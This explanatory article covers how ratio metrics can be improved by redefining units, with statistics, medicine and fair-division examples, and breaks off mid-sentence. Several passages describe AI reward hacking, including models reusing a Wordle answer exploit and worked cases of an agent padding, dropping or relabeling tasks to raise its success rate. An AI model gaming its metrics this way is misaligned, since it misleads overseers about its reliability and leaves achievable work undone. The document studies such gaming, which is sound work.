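# Optimizers that improve a ratio metric by changing the unit being averaged

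## How an average can improve when only its units change

A ratio metric is a score that divides one total by another, such as minutes per support ticket, clicks per page view, or passing tests as a share of all tests. Employers, hospitals, websites and AI developers use such scores to judge, and often reward, people and systems. A ratio can improve because the work got better or because a person or program changed what counts as one item of work.

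Suppose a support agent, human or software, closes 10 tickets in 120 minutes, an average of 12 minutes each. The agent then starts logging every ticket as two, one for the customer's question and one for the fix, so the same work appears as 20 tickets in 120 minutes. The reported average falls to 6 minutes, although no customer got an answer sooner.

The 120 minutes are the numerator, and the number of tickets is the denominator. The unit is whatever the denominator counts, which here is a ticket but elsewhere could be a request, a session, a test or a step of reasoning. An optimizer is any person, organisation, algorithm or AI agent that adjusts its behaviour to improve a score. Problems arise when the optimizer can influence what counts as a unit.

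Statisticians who work on A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, use "ratio metric" in a narrower sense. Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, reserve the term for scores whose unit of analysis is finer than the unit of randomisation. For example, a website might assign users at random but measure clicks per page view. The assignment fixes which users are in each group but not which page views are averaged, because a new version of the site can change how many pages each user opens.

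Even with honest data, an average depends on the unit chosen. Suppose one user views 100 pages and clicks on 10, and another views 2 pages and clicks on 1. The click rate per page view is 11 out of 102, or about 11%, but the average of the two users' rates is 30%. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) gives both formulas and cites a report from the search company Yandex that the two metrics can move in opposite directions. Specialists disagree about which to use. In *A Dirty Dozen*, a catalogue of mistakes from Microsoft's experiments, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) prefer the per-user average, partly because the experimenter controls the number of users. Jin and Ba avoid it because a user with no page views has no rate.

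### Five ways to change the unit

Suppose a programmer wants to raise the pass rate of a test suite in which 7 of 10 tests pass. In the first four rows below, the program under test does not change. The last row requires two categories, so its example is a call centre trying to shorten its calls.

| Move | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The programmer breaks each passing test into two smaller ones. | 14 of 17 pass (82%) |
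| Merging | The programmer combines the three failing tests into one. | 7 of 8 pass (88%) |
| Padding | The programmer adds ten trivial tests that cannot fail. | 17 of 20 pass (85%) |
| Dropping | The programmer marks two failing tests as "skipped", so the count leaves them out. | 7 of 8 pass (88%) |
| Reclassifying | A supervisor refiles a 20-minute call from "enquiries", which average 10 minutes, under "complaints", which average 30. | Both averages fall |

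Whether splitting or merging units improves an average depends on the metric. A help desk that reports minutes per ticket improves its average by splitting tickets, while a shop that reports revenue per order improves its average by merging two orders into one. Regrouping can also produce Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds within every group but reverses in the pooled data.

### Why people divide at all

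Erik Bernhardsson's *Ratio metrics*, a blog post about A/B tests at Spotify, advises teams to avoid ratios unless they have a really good reason, and to watch totals such as listening time, clicks and daily active users instead. One of its examples is average session length. If a change brings 10% more sessions and 5% more total listening time, the product has improved on both totals, but the average session is about 4.5% shorter.

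Totals alone are not enough to compare things of different sizes. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Measures of Disease Frequency* contrasts 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. Those two numbers don't show where flu is more common, because the populations are so different.

The other reason is statistical. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that one user's click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the user saw the link) is always between 0 and 1, whereas one user's number of clicks has no upper limit. A few very active people can therefore affect a count far more than a rate, and the rate is usually better at detecting a real change. They add that for many counts, the margin of error does not shrink as an experiment runs longer. Giving up ratios therefore has drawbacks, and companies have not done so. *Multi-Experiment Analysis*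 (2026) still describes many important online metrics as ratios, including conversion, click-through and retention rates.

A ratio is much safer when the change under test cannot touch the denominator. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) works through a case in which $Y$ is the number of days a person uses an app and $Z$ is the number of days since that person entered the experiment. Write $\bar{Y}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$ for the average number of active days under the new and the old version, and $\bar{Z}$ for the average number of days since entry. The proportional effect of the new version is its score divided by the old version's score:

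$$\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{new}}/\bar{Z}}{\bar{Y}_{\text{old}}/\bar{Z}}=\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{new}}}{\bar{Y}_{\text{old}}}.$$

The calendar fixes $Z$, so $Z$ cancels, leaving a comparison of active days. Experimenters call this the stable denominator assumption. Jin and Ba warn that it always needs a separate check on $Z$. They note that when the assumption fails, a bad change can drive away a firm's less active users and still raise revenue per user, because the enthusiasts stay.

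### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is one of two older ideas that describe much of this problem. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, about audit in British universities; *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship glossary, gives the page. For example, minutes per ticket may be a fair guide to a help desk's speed for years, but stop being one once the help desk pays bonuses based on it.

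Reward hacking is the corresponding idea in AI. Developers train many systems with a numerical reward, which is nearly always a proxy for what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is so strict that, across all stochastic policies (rules for choosing actions that may involve chance), two reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. But the theorem shows only that hacking is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy that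 training produces will do good or harm.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a collection from the AI company DeepMind, includes a well-known case. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The collection uses "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement itself, and cites reports of it in advanced reasoning models, including one by the evaluation group METR on OpenAI's o3. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often treat reward hacking as an instance of Goodhart's law.

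Changing the unit belongs in this family, and it is hard to catch because every individual record can be true. Each of the agent's 20 tickets describes work that the agent did, and each took 6 minutes, so an auditor who opens them one at a time will find nothing false. The manager makes the mistake later, by comparing 6 minutes with 12 as if both were times for the same kind of unit.

### Accident, side effect and reward

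The units being averaged sometimes change as a side effect of how a product works, so a change in them is not in itself evidence of gaming. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an experiment on the MSN.com home page in which a one-line code change made links open in a new browser tab instead of the same one. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, which looked like a serious fault, but the group with new tabs also had 7.8% fewer home page loads. Under the old design, people who had followed a link pressed the back button and reloaded the home page, and those reloads were fast because the browser had stored a copy. With new tabs, the home page stayed open and nobody needed to reload it, so those fast loads dropped out of the average.

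In other cases the units change because the product really did improve. Chris Zacharias, a former YouTube developer, recalls in *Page Weight Matters* that a project called Feather cut the site's video page from as much as 1.2 megabytes to 98 kilobytes. After a week of data from a fraction of YouTube's traffic, average loading time had gone up. In parts of Southeast Asia, South America, Africa and Siberia, the old page would have taken more than 20 minutes to load, so people there had not used the site. The Feather page took a little over two minutes, so they started using it, and their slow connections entered the average for the first time. This account rests on one engineer's recollection and doesn't include a figure for the overall rise.

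Dmitriev and colleagues report a better-measured case of the same kind. MSN moved a block of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, and the block's click-through rate fell by 40%. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw it rose by 200%. Revenue also rose. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, found the pattern common enough to warn that ratio metrics "are easily fooled". Working from 153 A/B comparisons on two short-video platforms, they saw high-confidence ratio results that went in the opposite direction to the platforms' main long-term measure. Their example is likes per video played. Increases in likes and plays are both good, but the ratio drops if plays grow faster than likes.

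Units can also change because the score rewards the change. In 2004/5 the UK's National Health Service began to pay family doctors according to the proportion of eligible patients who received appropriate treatment. The eligible patients were those the practice itself had reported as having the disease, minus those it had reported as unsuitable for treatment, so doctors could influence both parts of the denominator. In *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) conclude that practices "acted on denominators as well as numerators". The effect seems to have been small. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the study estimated that in 2005 practices that had passed the upper payment threshold the year before excluded 7.2% of patients, while those that had fallen short excluded 8.6%. The post describes the gap as deliberate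 misuse of the rules, but Gravelle and colleagues write more cautiously that the differences "suggest gaming".

A score can reward a change of unit that nobody intended, and the effect on the average is the same as if the change were deliberate. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, make this argument about research methods. Laboratories differ in their habits, some habits lead to more publications, and the laboratories that publish most train the next generation and serve as models for everyone else. Those conditions are enough for poor methods to spread. In their computer model, methods get worse even though no scientist cheats. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, repeats the point that methodology declines even if no one changes their behaviour strategically.

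The same reasoning applies to the help desk. Suppose a few agents open a new ticket for each follow-up question to keep their records tidy. Their averages look good, so the manager asks them to train the newcomers, and within a year the whole desk works that way. An AI training algorithm does something similar much faster, since it strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

An AI agent can also find exploits by trial and error while it is working on a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three recent models played runs of ten games of Wordle, with a way to get at the hidden answer and a memory that lasted from game to game. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the exploit. Once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this set-up. Reading the answer is a cruder exploit than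 changing a unit, but a model could arrive at either by stumbling on something that scores well and repeating it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The three situations can look identical in a table of averages, so telling them apart depends heavily on where the evidence comes from. Administrative records from hospitals, call centres, universities and railways cover large numbers of people with money or reputation at stake, over years. But these records make it hard to establish cause. A practice may exclude more patients because it is gaming the rules or because its patients are frailer. Randomised experiments deal with that problem, since chance alone decides who gets the new version, but many of the cases they reveal are accidents and side effects.

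Experiments on training AI models allow even tighter control. The researcher writes the reward, so they can switch it from an average over steps to a total, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A result from one training set-up may not hold in another. Records of coding agents at work are closer to ordinary use, but they often lack a comparison run to show what the agent would have done under a different score. Published scores of language models can help answer the narrower question of how far a ranking depends on the unit in the denominator, which arises even when nobody has tried to game the metric.

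## The arithmetic of adding, dropping and regrouping units

Splitting, merging, padding and dropping look like four different tricks, but one rule about averages covers them all. Suppose $n$ units have an average value of $A$, and someone adds $m$ more units whose average value is $v$. The old units contribute $nA$ to the total and the new ones contribute $mv$, so the new average is

$$\frac{nA+mv}{n+m}=A+\frac{m(v-A)}{n+m}.$$

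The average rises exactly when $v$ is greater than $A$, even if the original units stay just as they were. Dropping is the reverse. Taking away $m$ units with an average of $v$ leaves

$$\frac{nA-mv}{n-m}=A+\frac{m(A-v)}{n-m},$$

which is higher than $A$ exactly when the dropped units were below average.

In the test suite where 7 of 10 tests pass, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives an $A$ of 0.7. Adding a test that cannot fail adds a 1, which raises the pass rate, and so does splitting a passing test in two. Merging three failing tests into one also raises the rate, because it removes two 0s. On the help desk, where a lower average is better, a second ticket for work that the agent has already logged adds a unit of zero minutes, which lowers any average above zero.

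The rule applies even when the extra unit is worth having. When MSN moved its block of links higher up the home page, the extra views produced clicks at only about 37% of the old rate. The additional clicks were a gain for MSN, but the lower rate on those views reduced the overall click-through rate.

Dropping one kind of unit can also create a reason to drop another, because it raises the average that the rest are compared with. Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of four kinds of task and succeeds on 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of them, for an average of 70%. If it stops accepting the 40% kind, its average rises to 80%. The 70% kind, which used to match the average, is now below it, and dropping that too raises the average to 85%. The 80% kind is then below average as well. An agent with a free choice of work and no other goal would end up doing only the 90% kind. In practice, a minimum workload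 or compulsory duties usually stop the process earlier.

### The price of an extra unit

Maximizing a ratio is a standard problem in operations research, called fractional programming. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, published an algorithm for it based on a theorem that R. Jagannathan had proved the year before. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976) state the theorem in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*. Let $N$ be the numerator and $D$ the denominator, both depending on the optimizer's choice, and suppose $D$ is always positive. The maximum of $N/D$ is $\lambda$ if and only if the maximum of $N-\lambda D$ is zero.

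If $\lambda$ is the best ratio available, then $N/D\le\lambda$ for every choice, and multiplying by $D$ gives $N-\lambda D\le 0$. The two sides are equal only for the choices that reach the best ratio, so whatever maximises $N/D$ also maximises $N-\lambda D$. Conversely, if $N-\lambda D$ never exceeds zero and equals zero for some choice, then dividing by $D$ shows that $N/D$ never exceeds $\lambda$ and equals $\lambda$ for that same choice.

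Each unit in the denominator subtracts $\lambda$ from $N-\lambda D$, so adding a unit increases the expression only if that unit adds more than $\lambda$ to the numerator. This is the same rule as in the previous section, except that it compares the unit with the best average the optimizer could reach instead of its current average.

Suppose an agent must attempt 10 tasks, of which it will complete 6. It may also take on any of three more batches of 10 tasks each, in which it would complete 9, 7 and 5. Dinkelbach's method starts with a guess at $\lambda$, takes every batch whose success rate is above $\lambda$, uses the resulting overall success rate as the next guess, and stops when the rate no longer changes.

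| Round | Price per task ($\lambda$) | Optional batches that pay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | The 9 and the 7 | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| 2 | 0.733 | The 9 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 3 | 0.75 | The 9 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the first round, the batch with 7 successes is worth taking on because 7 exceeds the threshold of 10 × 0.60. In the second round it isn't, because the threshold has risen. If the agent took on everything, it would complete 27 of 40 tasks, a success rate of 67.5%. To maximise its rate, it completes 15 and leaves 12 achievable tasks undone. The threshold also depends on the agent's own ability, so an agent that does better at its best work has reason to refuse more useful work.

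When an optimizer is trying to lower a ratio, such as minutes per ticket, adding a unit helps if it adds less to the numerator than the current average. If the average is 12 minutes, each additional ticket allows 12 more minutes of work without raising the average. An agent who spends 30 seconds opening a duplicate ticket can therefore spend 11.5 more minutes on other tickets and keep the average at 12.

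Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, study the version closest to padding and dropping. Each item has one number for the numerator and another for the denominator, and the solver decides only whether to include it. Dinkelbach's algorithm can solve such problems in few rounds. According to *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm*, it converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by an ever larger factor each round. An optimizer can solve the example above without this theory by repeatedly comparing each possible unit with the current average.

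### Simpson's paradox

Units often differ in kind as well as in value. When some are easy and others hard, for example, the pooled average depends on the proportion of each kind as well as on the results within it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* recounts that Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 noticed that pooling can distort a comparison. The effect is named after Edward H. Simpson, who described it in a short paper in 1951. In his example, a treatment is associated with better survival among men and among women, but the advantage disappears when the two tables are added together. *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) quotes Simpson's verdict that the treatment "can hardly be rejected as valueless to the race". A version in which the comparison reverses, rather than disappears, had appeared in a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest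 Nagel.

A well-known medical dataset shows a full reversal. It compares the success rates of open surgery for kidney stones and closed procedures, which avoid a large incision. Each group had 350 patients.

| | Open surgery | Closed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

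Open surgery did better than closed procedures on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors tended to use open surgery for them, so they made up three-quarters of the open surgery cases and less than a quarter of the closed ones.

The doctors had medical reasons for dividing the patients as they did. An optimizer can produce the same pattern by changing its own workload. Suppose an AI agent has these results in two successive weeks:

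| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 323 of 380 (85%) |
| Hard tasks | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All tasks | 80 of 100 (80%) | 329 of 400 (82.25%) |

The agent got worse at both kinds of task, but its score rose. The whole increase is a mix effect. With the first week's mix of tasks, the second week's success rates would have given a score of 74%. The 300 extra easy tasks raised the average because their success rate was 85%. With only 200 easy tasks in the second week, the score would have been exactly 80%, and any more easy tasks would have raised it above the first week's score.

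Replacing the ratio with a total would not have exposed the decline, since completed tasks rose from 80 to 329. If people wanted those extra tasks done, the second week may well have been more useful. But a manager who takes 82.25% to mean that the agent has become more reliable will be wrong about every kind of task it does.

Pearl explains why such reversals seem impossible. People correctly feel sure that a drug cannot harm men, harm women and help the population as a whole. The "sure-thing" theorem shows that an action which makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, "provided that the action does not change the distribution of the subpopulations". This condition holds for a drug, which does not change how many patients are men, but fails for an agent that can generate, accept or refuse tasks and so changes how many of them are easy.

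### The Will Rogers phenomenon

An optimizer can also raise averages without adding or dropping anything, by moving a unit from one group to another. Take the groups {5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, which have averages of 6.5 and 2.5. Moving the 5 gives {6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, with averages of 7 and 3. Both averages rise, though the eight numbers and their overall average of 4.5 stay the same.

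This is the rule for adding and dropping, applied once to each group. The 5 was below the average of the group it left and above the average of the group it joined. Moving any unit whose value lies between the two averages from the upper group to the lower raises both. The move can be repeated. Moving the 6 next raises the averages to 7.5 and 3.5, and moving the 7 raises them to 8 and 4, leaving a single number in the upper group.

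The effect gets its name from a joke that people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. Later writers attributed the joke to the comedian Will Rogers, on thin evidence. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) brought the name into medicine in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*. They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and in each of the three main stages, which describe how far a cancer has spread.

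Much of the apparent progress in treatment was a change in diagnosis. New imaging could find small secondary tumours that earlier doctors would have missed, so patients who would once have counted as early-stage now counted as late-stage. They were sicker than the other early-stage patients and healthier than the other late-stage ones, so moving them raised survival in both stages. Survival also rose for the whole group, which moving patients between stages cannot cause. Feinstein and colleagues attribute that rise to a "zero-time shift". Survival time runs from the start of treatment or diagnosis, so an earlier start makes it longer even if the patient dies on the same day. When they regrouped the patients by symptoms, which new imaging does not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates.

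A 1990 follow-up study, reported in Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999), *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*, isolated the effect of regrouping more cleanly by grading the same patients twice, once with only the older kind of diagnostic data and once with everything available. Migration from stages I and II into stage III was 15%. Six-month survival rose by 6 percentage points to 89% in stage I, by 1 point to 62% in stage II, and by 5 points to 44% in stage III. No patient lived longer, since both gradings covered the same people. A system with more stages gave patients more chances to move. Migration rose to 25%, and survival in the most severe group, IIIB, rose from 37% to 45%. By the same logic, an agent that sorts its tasks into twenty categories has more borderline cases to reclassify than one that uses two.

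New staging rules can have a similar effect without a new scanner. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* covers a UK cancer network that restaged its patients under a revised edition of the staging manual. The revision moved 11.9% of them to a different stage and artificially changed survival rates in the two early stages. Yet the new stages predicted patients' prospects better than the old ones. Regrouping can therefore improve how cases are classified and still make comparisons across the change misleading.

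A quality target can also raise an average by regrouping patients. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews an American accreditation rule that requires hospitals to examine lymph nodes from at least four locations when they operate to cure lung cancer. It cites registry data on 16,800 patients whose examined nodes showed no cancer. Their survival improved with the number of nodes examined, up to about 11 to 16, which the registry researchers attributed to fewer staging errors rather than any benefit from removing nodes. A more thorough search finds hidden cancer in some patients and takes them out of the "no cancer in the nodes" group, so average survival rises among those who remain. A hospital that began to comply could therefore report better survival in that group even if the extra examination helped no one in it.

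In a 1987 review of cancer statistics, the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, had warned of the equivalent of padding. Screening finds many slow-growing tumours that might never have caused symptoms. Once doctors count these as cancer, the survival rate rises even if treatment has not improved.

### Averaging ratios and dividing totals

Results from several groups can be combined by averaging the group averages or by averaging all the individual numbers, and regrouping can change the first result without changing the second. In the example with eight numbers, the average of the two group averages rose from 4.5 to 5 after the move, while the overall average stayed the same.

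Suppose group $i$ has numerator $N_i$ and denominator $D_i$, and there are $k$ groups. The ratio of totals adds everything up before dividing, while the average of ratios divides within each group and then averages:

$$\text{ratio of totals}=\frac{N_1+\dots+N_k}{D_1+\dots+D_k},\qquad \text{average of ratios}=\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{N_1}{D_1}+\dots+\frac{N_k}{D_k}\right).$$

The ratio of totals gives every unit the same weight, so large groups dominate it. The average of ratios gives every group the same weight, however small the group is. They can disagree about whether things got better. Suppose a programmer maintains a large project and a small one:

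| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large project | 900 of 1,000 tests pass (90%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Small project | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Ratio of totals | 905 of 1,010 (89.6%) | 888 of 1,010 (87.9%) |
| Average of ratios | 70% | 84% |

Both results are correct. A user who depends on one randomly chosen feature is worse off than before, assuming features are spread evenly over the tests, while the average project has improved.

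An optimizer can game the two formulas in different ways. Under the average of ratios, repairing one test in the small project adds 5 percentage points to the score, while repairing one in the large project adds 0.05. Deleting the small project's two failing tests would raise the average of ratios from 84% to 94%, but the ratio of totals only from 87.9% to 88.1%. Adding thousands of trivial passing tests to the large project could bring the ratio of totals close to 100%, but the average of ratios could not exceed 90% while the small project stayed at 80%.

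The average of ratios also lacks Dinkelbach's single threshold. A new unit helps if it beats the average of its own group, so each group has its own threshold. A batch of new tests with an 85% pass rate would lower the large project's average of 88% and raise the small project's average of 80%. A programmer who could choose where to file the batch would put it in the small project. Maximising a sum of several ratios is also mathematically harder than maximising one. Frenk and Schaible, in *Fractional Programming*, treat sums of ratios as a separate class and note that researchers have made only limited progress on it.

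### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers call a version of this problem the modifiable areal unit problem. Their data often cover areas, such as districts or postcodes, with boundaries drawn for administrative convenience. In 1934 C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl showed that the strength of a correlation in census data depends on how the analyst groups the census tracts. The geographer Stan Openshaw later studied the effect in detail.

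In a hypothetical square town of four blocks with 100 residents each, 10 people are ill in each western block and 30 in each eastern block. Dividing the town into a western and an eastern district gives illness rates of 10% and 30%, while dividing it into a northern and a southern district gives 20% in both. Either way, each district has 200 people and the rate for the whole town is 20%. But a health programme for districts with a rate above 25% would help the eastern half under the first division and nobody under the second.

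Geographers call this the zoning effect and distinguish it from the scale effect, in which results change with the size of the areas. Correlations, for instance, generally get stronger as areas get larger. Both effects can occur without any intent to mislead, because someone has to draw the boundaries and there is often no natural place to put them.

Software has no natural boundaries either. One programmer may write a single test that tries 100 inputs and fails if any of them fails, while another writes 100 tests with one input each. If 99 of the inputs work, the first programmer has a pass rate of 0% and the second has 99%, for identical code. This gap shows that the programmers used different units, but further evidence, such as a change of practice just after a bonus scheme began, would be needed to suggest that either was gaming the score. Some scores depend on such choices more than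 others, according to their formulas, and some measures do not change at all when units split or merge.

### When to pool and when to separate

When pooled and grouped figures disagree, the pooled figures can be the right ones, even though they are less detailed. Alongside its treatment data, Simpson's paper describes a pack of cards in which two features are unrelated overall, but become related within each pile when the cards are sorted by a contrived rule. Simpson wrote that the combined table gives the sensible answer in this case.

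Pearl uses a pair of coins to show how selecting data can create a relationship. Two fair coins land independently. But if someone records only the tosses with at least one tail, then whenever one coin in the record shows heads, the other must show tails. Dropping units from a log of an agent's work can create a relationship between independent quantities in the same way.

In an example that Pearl takes from the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, the same numbers lead to opposite conclusions depending on what caused them. If the groups are men and women, and sex influenced both who took a drug and who recovered, the pooled comparison mixes the drug's effect with the effect of sex. The separate tables are then right. If the groups are instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients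 with the same blood pressure hides part of the drug's effect. In that case the pooled table is right.

For a single grouping variable, Pearl gives two conditions for trusting the separate tables. The action under study must not affect the variable, and the variable must block every other route that could link the action and the outcome. If stone size was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the chance of success, the kidney data meet both conditions and open surgery was the better treatment. If the surgeons also differed in skill, for example, even the separate tables could mislead. Pearl notes that sometimes neither the pooled nor the grouped figures are right, and that adding one factor after another can reverse a comparison repeatedly.

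Comparing patients stage by stage can mislead even in a randomised trial. Testa and colleagues describe trials in which the treatment itself helps doctors determine the stage, such as an operation that reveals cancer the scans missed. Treated patients then get accurate stages, while some untreated patients stay in stages that are too low. As a result, treated patients appear to do better within each stage even if the treatment is useless. Comparing all the patients in each arm avoids this problem because they were randomly assigned before any operation.

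The same choice arises with the agent whose score rose from 80% to 82.25%. The separate rows show that a given task was no more likely to succeed in the second week, provided that the easy tasks were equally easy in both weeks and the hard ones equally hard. But both rows can fall even when results improve. Suppose a help desk has 100 customers, 50 with easy problems and 50 with hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, or 65 in all. It then starts asking customers for an error log before work begins, which turns 30 of the hard problems into fairly easy ones. The desk now solves 85% of the 80 easy problems and 30% of the 20 hardest, or 74 in all. The success rate fell in both categories, but nine more customers got help. The pooled figure is the right one here because the new procedure changed which problems counted as easy or hard but could not change the number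 of customers.

An agent that controls both its workload and its labels can make both its pooled score and its category scores misleading. It can raise the pooled score by taking on easy tasks, and raise the score in each category by relabeling its worst "easy" tasks as "hard".

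## Which measures survive splitting and merging

If a help desk uses a score that stays the same however agents divide their work, agents can't raise their scores by logging one ticket as two. Few formulas have this property, and it takes only a short argument to identify them.

Let $f(x)$ be the amount that a piece of work of size $x$ adds to a total, where size might mean minutes, words or dollars. Dividing a piece of size $x+y$ into pieces of sizes $x$ and $y$ leaves the total unchanged only if

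$$f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y).$$

Let $f(x)$ be the amount that a piece of size $x$ counts for. If splitting or merging pieces never changes the total, then $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ for all sizes. Three equal parts must therefore each count for a third of the whole, and similarly $f(q)=q\,f(1)$ for every fraction $q$. This extends to all other sizes under the mild condition that no piece counts for less than zero. A larger piece then never counts for less than a smaller one, and since every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it on both sides, $f(x)=cx$ for some constant $c$. Without such a condition, other solutions exist in theory, but their values have no upper or lower limit on any range of sizes, however narrow, so nobody could use them as a score.

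A count of tickets does not survive splitting, because each ticket adds 1 whatever its size, so two halves add 2. Any average per ticket therefore fails too, even if splitting leaves its numerator unchanged. The same is true of a language model's average prediction error per token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes) and of a training reward averaged over reasoning steps.

A ratio survives splitting and merging if its numerator and denominator both add up across pieces. If a translator makes 30 errors in 10,000 words, the error rate is 3 per 1,000 words. Delivering a long document as five short ones changes neither total, so the rate stays at 3, but errors per document would fall because there are more documents.

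### Dividing a bankrupt firm's money

Economists have worked out the same argument for people who share a fixed sum. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, use the example of a bankrupt firm that has 6 left and owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule pays each creditor the same amount, up to their claim, so they receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

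Suppose one of the larger creditors splits the claim of 3 into two claims of 1.5 under different names. The rule pays both new claims in full and leaves 2 for the other large creditor, so the creditor who split gains 0.5 at the other's expense. A proportional rule prevents this because it pays 6/7 for each unit of claim. A claim of 3 receives 18/7, or about 2.57, whether or not it is split.

Ju and colleagues prove that, with one kind of claim and at least three potential claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that distributes the whole sum, never makes a negative award, and lets nobody gain by splitting or merging claims. They hold the total of all claims and the sum available constant, and consider the award for a claim of size $x$. Because nobody can gain by splitting or merging, the award must be additive in $x$. Because it also can't be negative, it must be linear, and distributing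 the whole sum determines the constant of proportionality.

Equal division can be manipulated if creditors can add names to the list. When 6 is divided equally among three creditors, each gets 2, and they can't gain by transferring claims to one another because the rule ignores claims. But a creditor who registers under two names gets two of the four shares, each now 1.5, for a total of 3. An average that gives every ticket equal weight can be manipulated the same way if agents can open tickets at will.

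Ju and colleagues show that under any rule immune to splitting and merging, a claim of zero receives nothing, and removing it changes nobody else's award. A duplicate ticket that records no work would therefore not affect a score based on such a rule.

The theorem also applies outside bankruptcy. If possible states of the world replace the creditors and probability replaces the money, a version of it yields Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. The requirement is then that an event's probability should not depend on how its initial probability is divided among the states that make it up. However, the result requires that awards can take any value. Ju and colleagues note that no rule meets the conditions if awards must be whole numbers.

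### Waiting in a queue

Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, studies users who share a machine that runs one job at a time and who want to finish early. Running the shortest jobs first minimizes the total delay, where a job's delay is the time until it finishes.

Suppose one user has a 4-hour job and another has a 3-hour job. The shorter job runs first and finishes at hour 3, and the longer one finishes at hour 7. If the first user submits two 2-hour jobs instead, both run before the 3-hour job, so the first user finishes at hour 4 and the other waits until hour 7. An earlier working paper, *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling* (2005), describes users who submit these pieces under different aliases, so the machine's operator can't simply put them back together.

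Running the longest jobs first creates the opposite incentive, to merge jobs. A user with two 2-hour jobs would wait behind the 3-hour job and finish at hour 7. If the user merged them into one 4-hour job, it would run first and finish at hour 4. Moulin shows that every deterministic protocol is open to splitting, merging or both.

The remedy is a lottery that Moulin calls the Proportional rule. It draws the job that will run last, with probabilities proportional to size, then draws the second-to-last from the remaining jobs in the same way, and so on. With jobs of 4 and 3 hours, the longer job runs last with probability 4/7 and finishes at hour 7. Otherwise it runs first and finishes at hour 4. Its expected finishing time is

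$$\frac{4}{7}\times 7+\frac{3}{7}\times 4=\frac{40}{7}\approx 5.71.$$

After a split into two 2-hour pieces, each piece has a 2/7 chance of running last, so the chance that one of them does is still 4/7. If one does, the user finishes at hour 7. With probability 3/7, the 3-hour job runs last and the user finishes at hour 4. The expected finishing time is again 40/7 hours.

The same reasoning works with more users. Someone else's job of size $y$ delays a user only if one of the user's pieces comes after it. If the user's pieces have a total size of $x$, the chance of that is $x/(x+y)$, however many pieces there are. Splitting therefore doesn't change the user's expected wait. It can still hurt other people:

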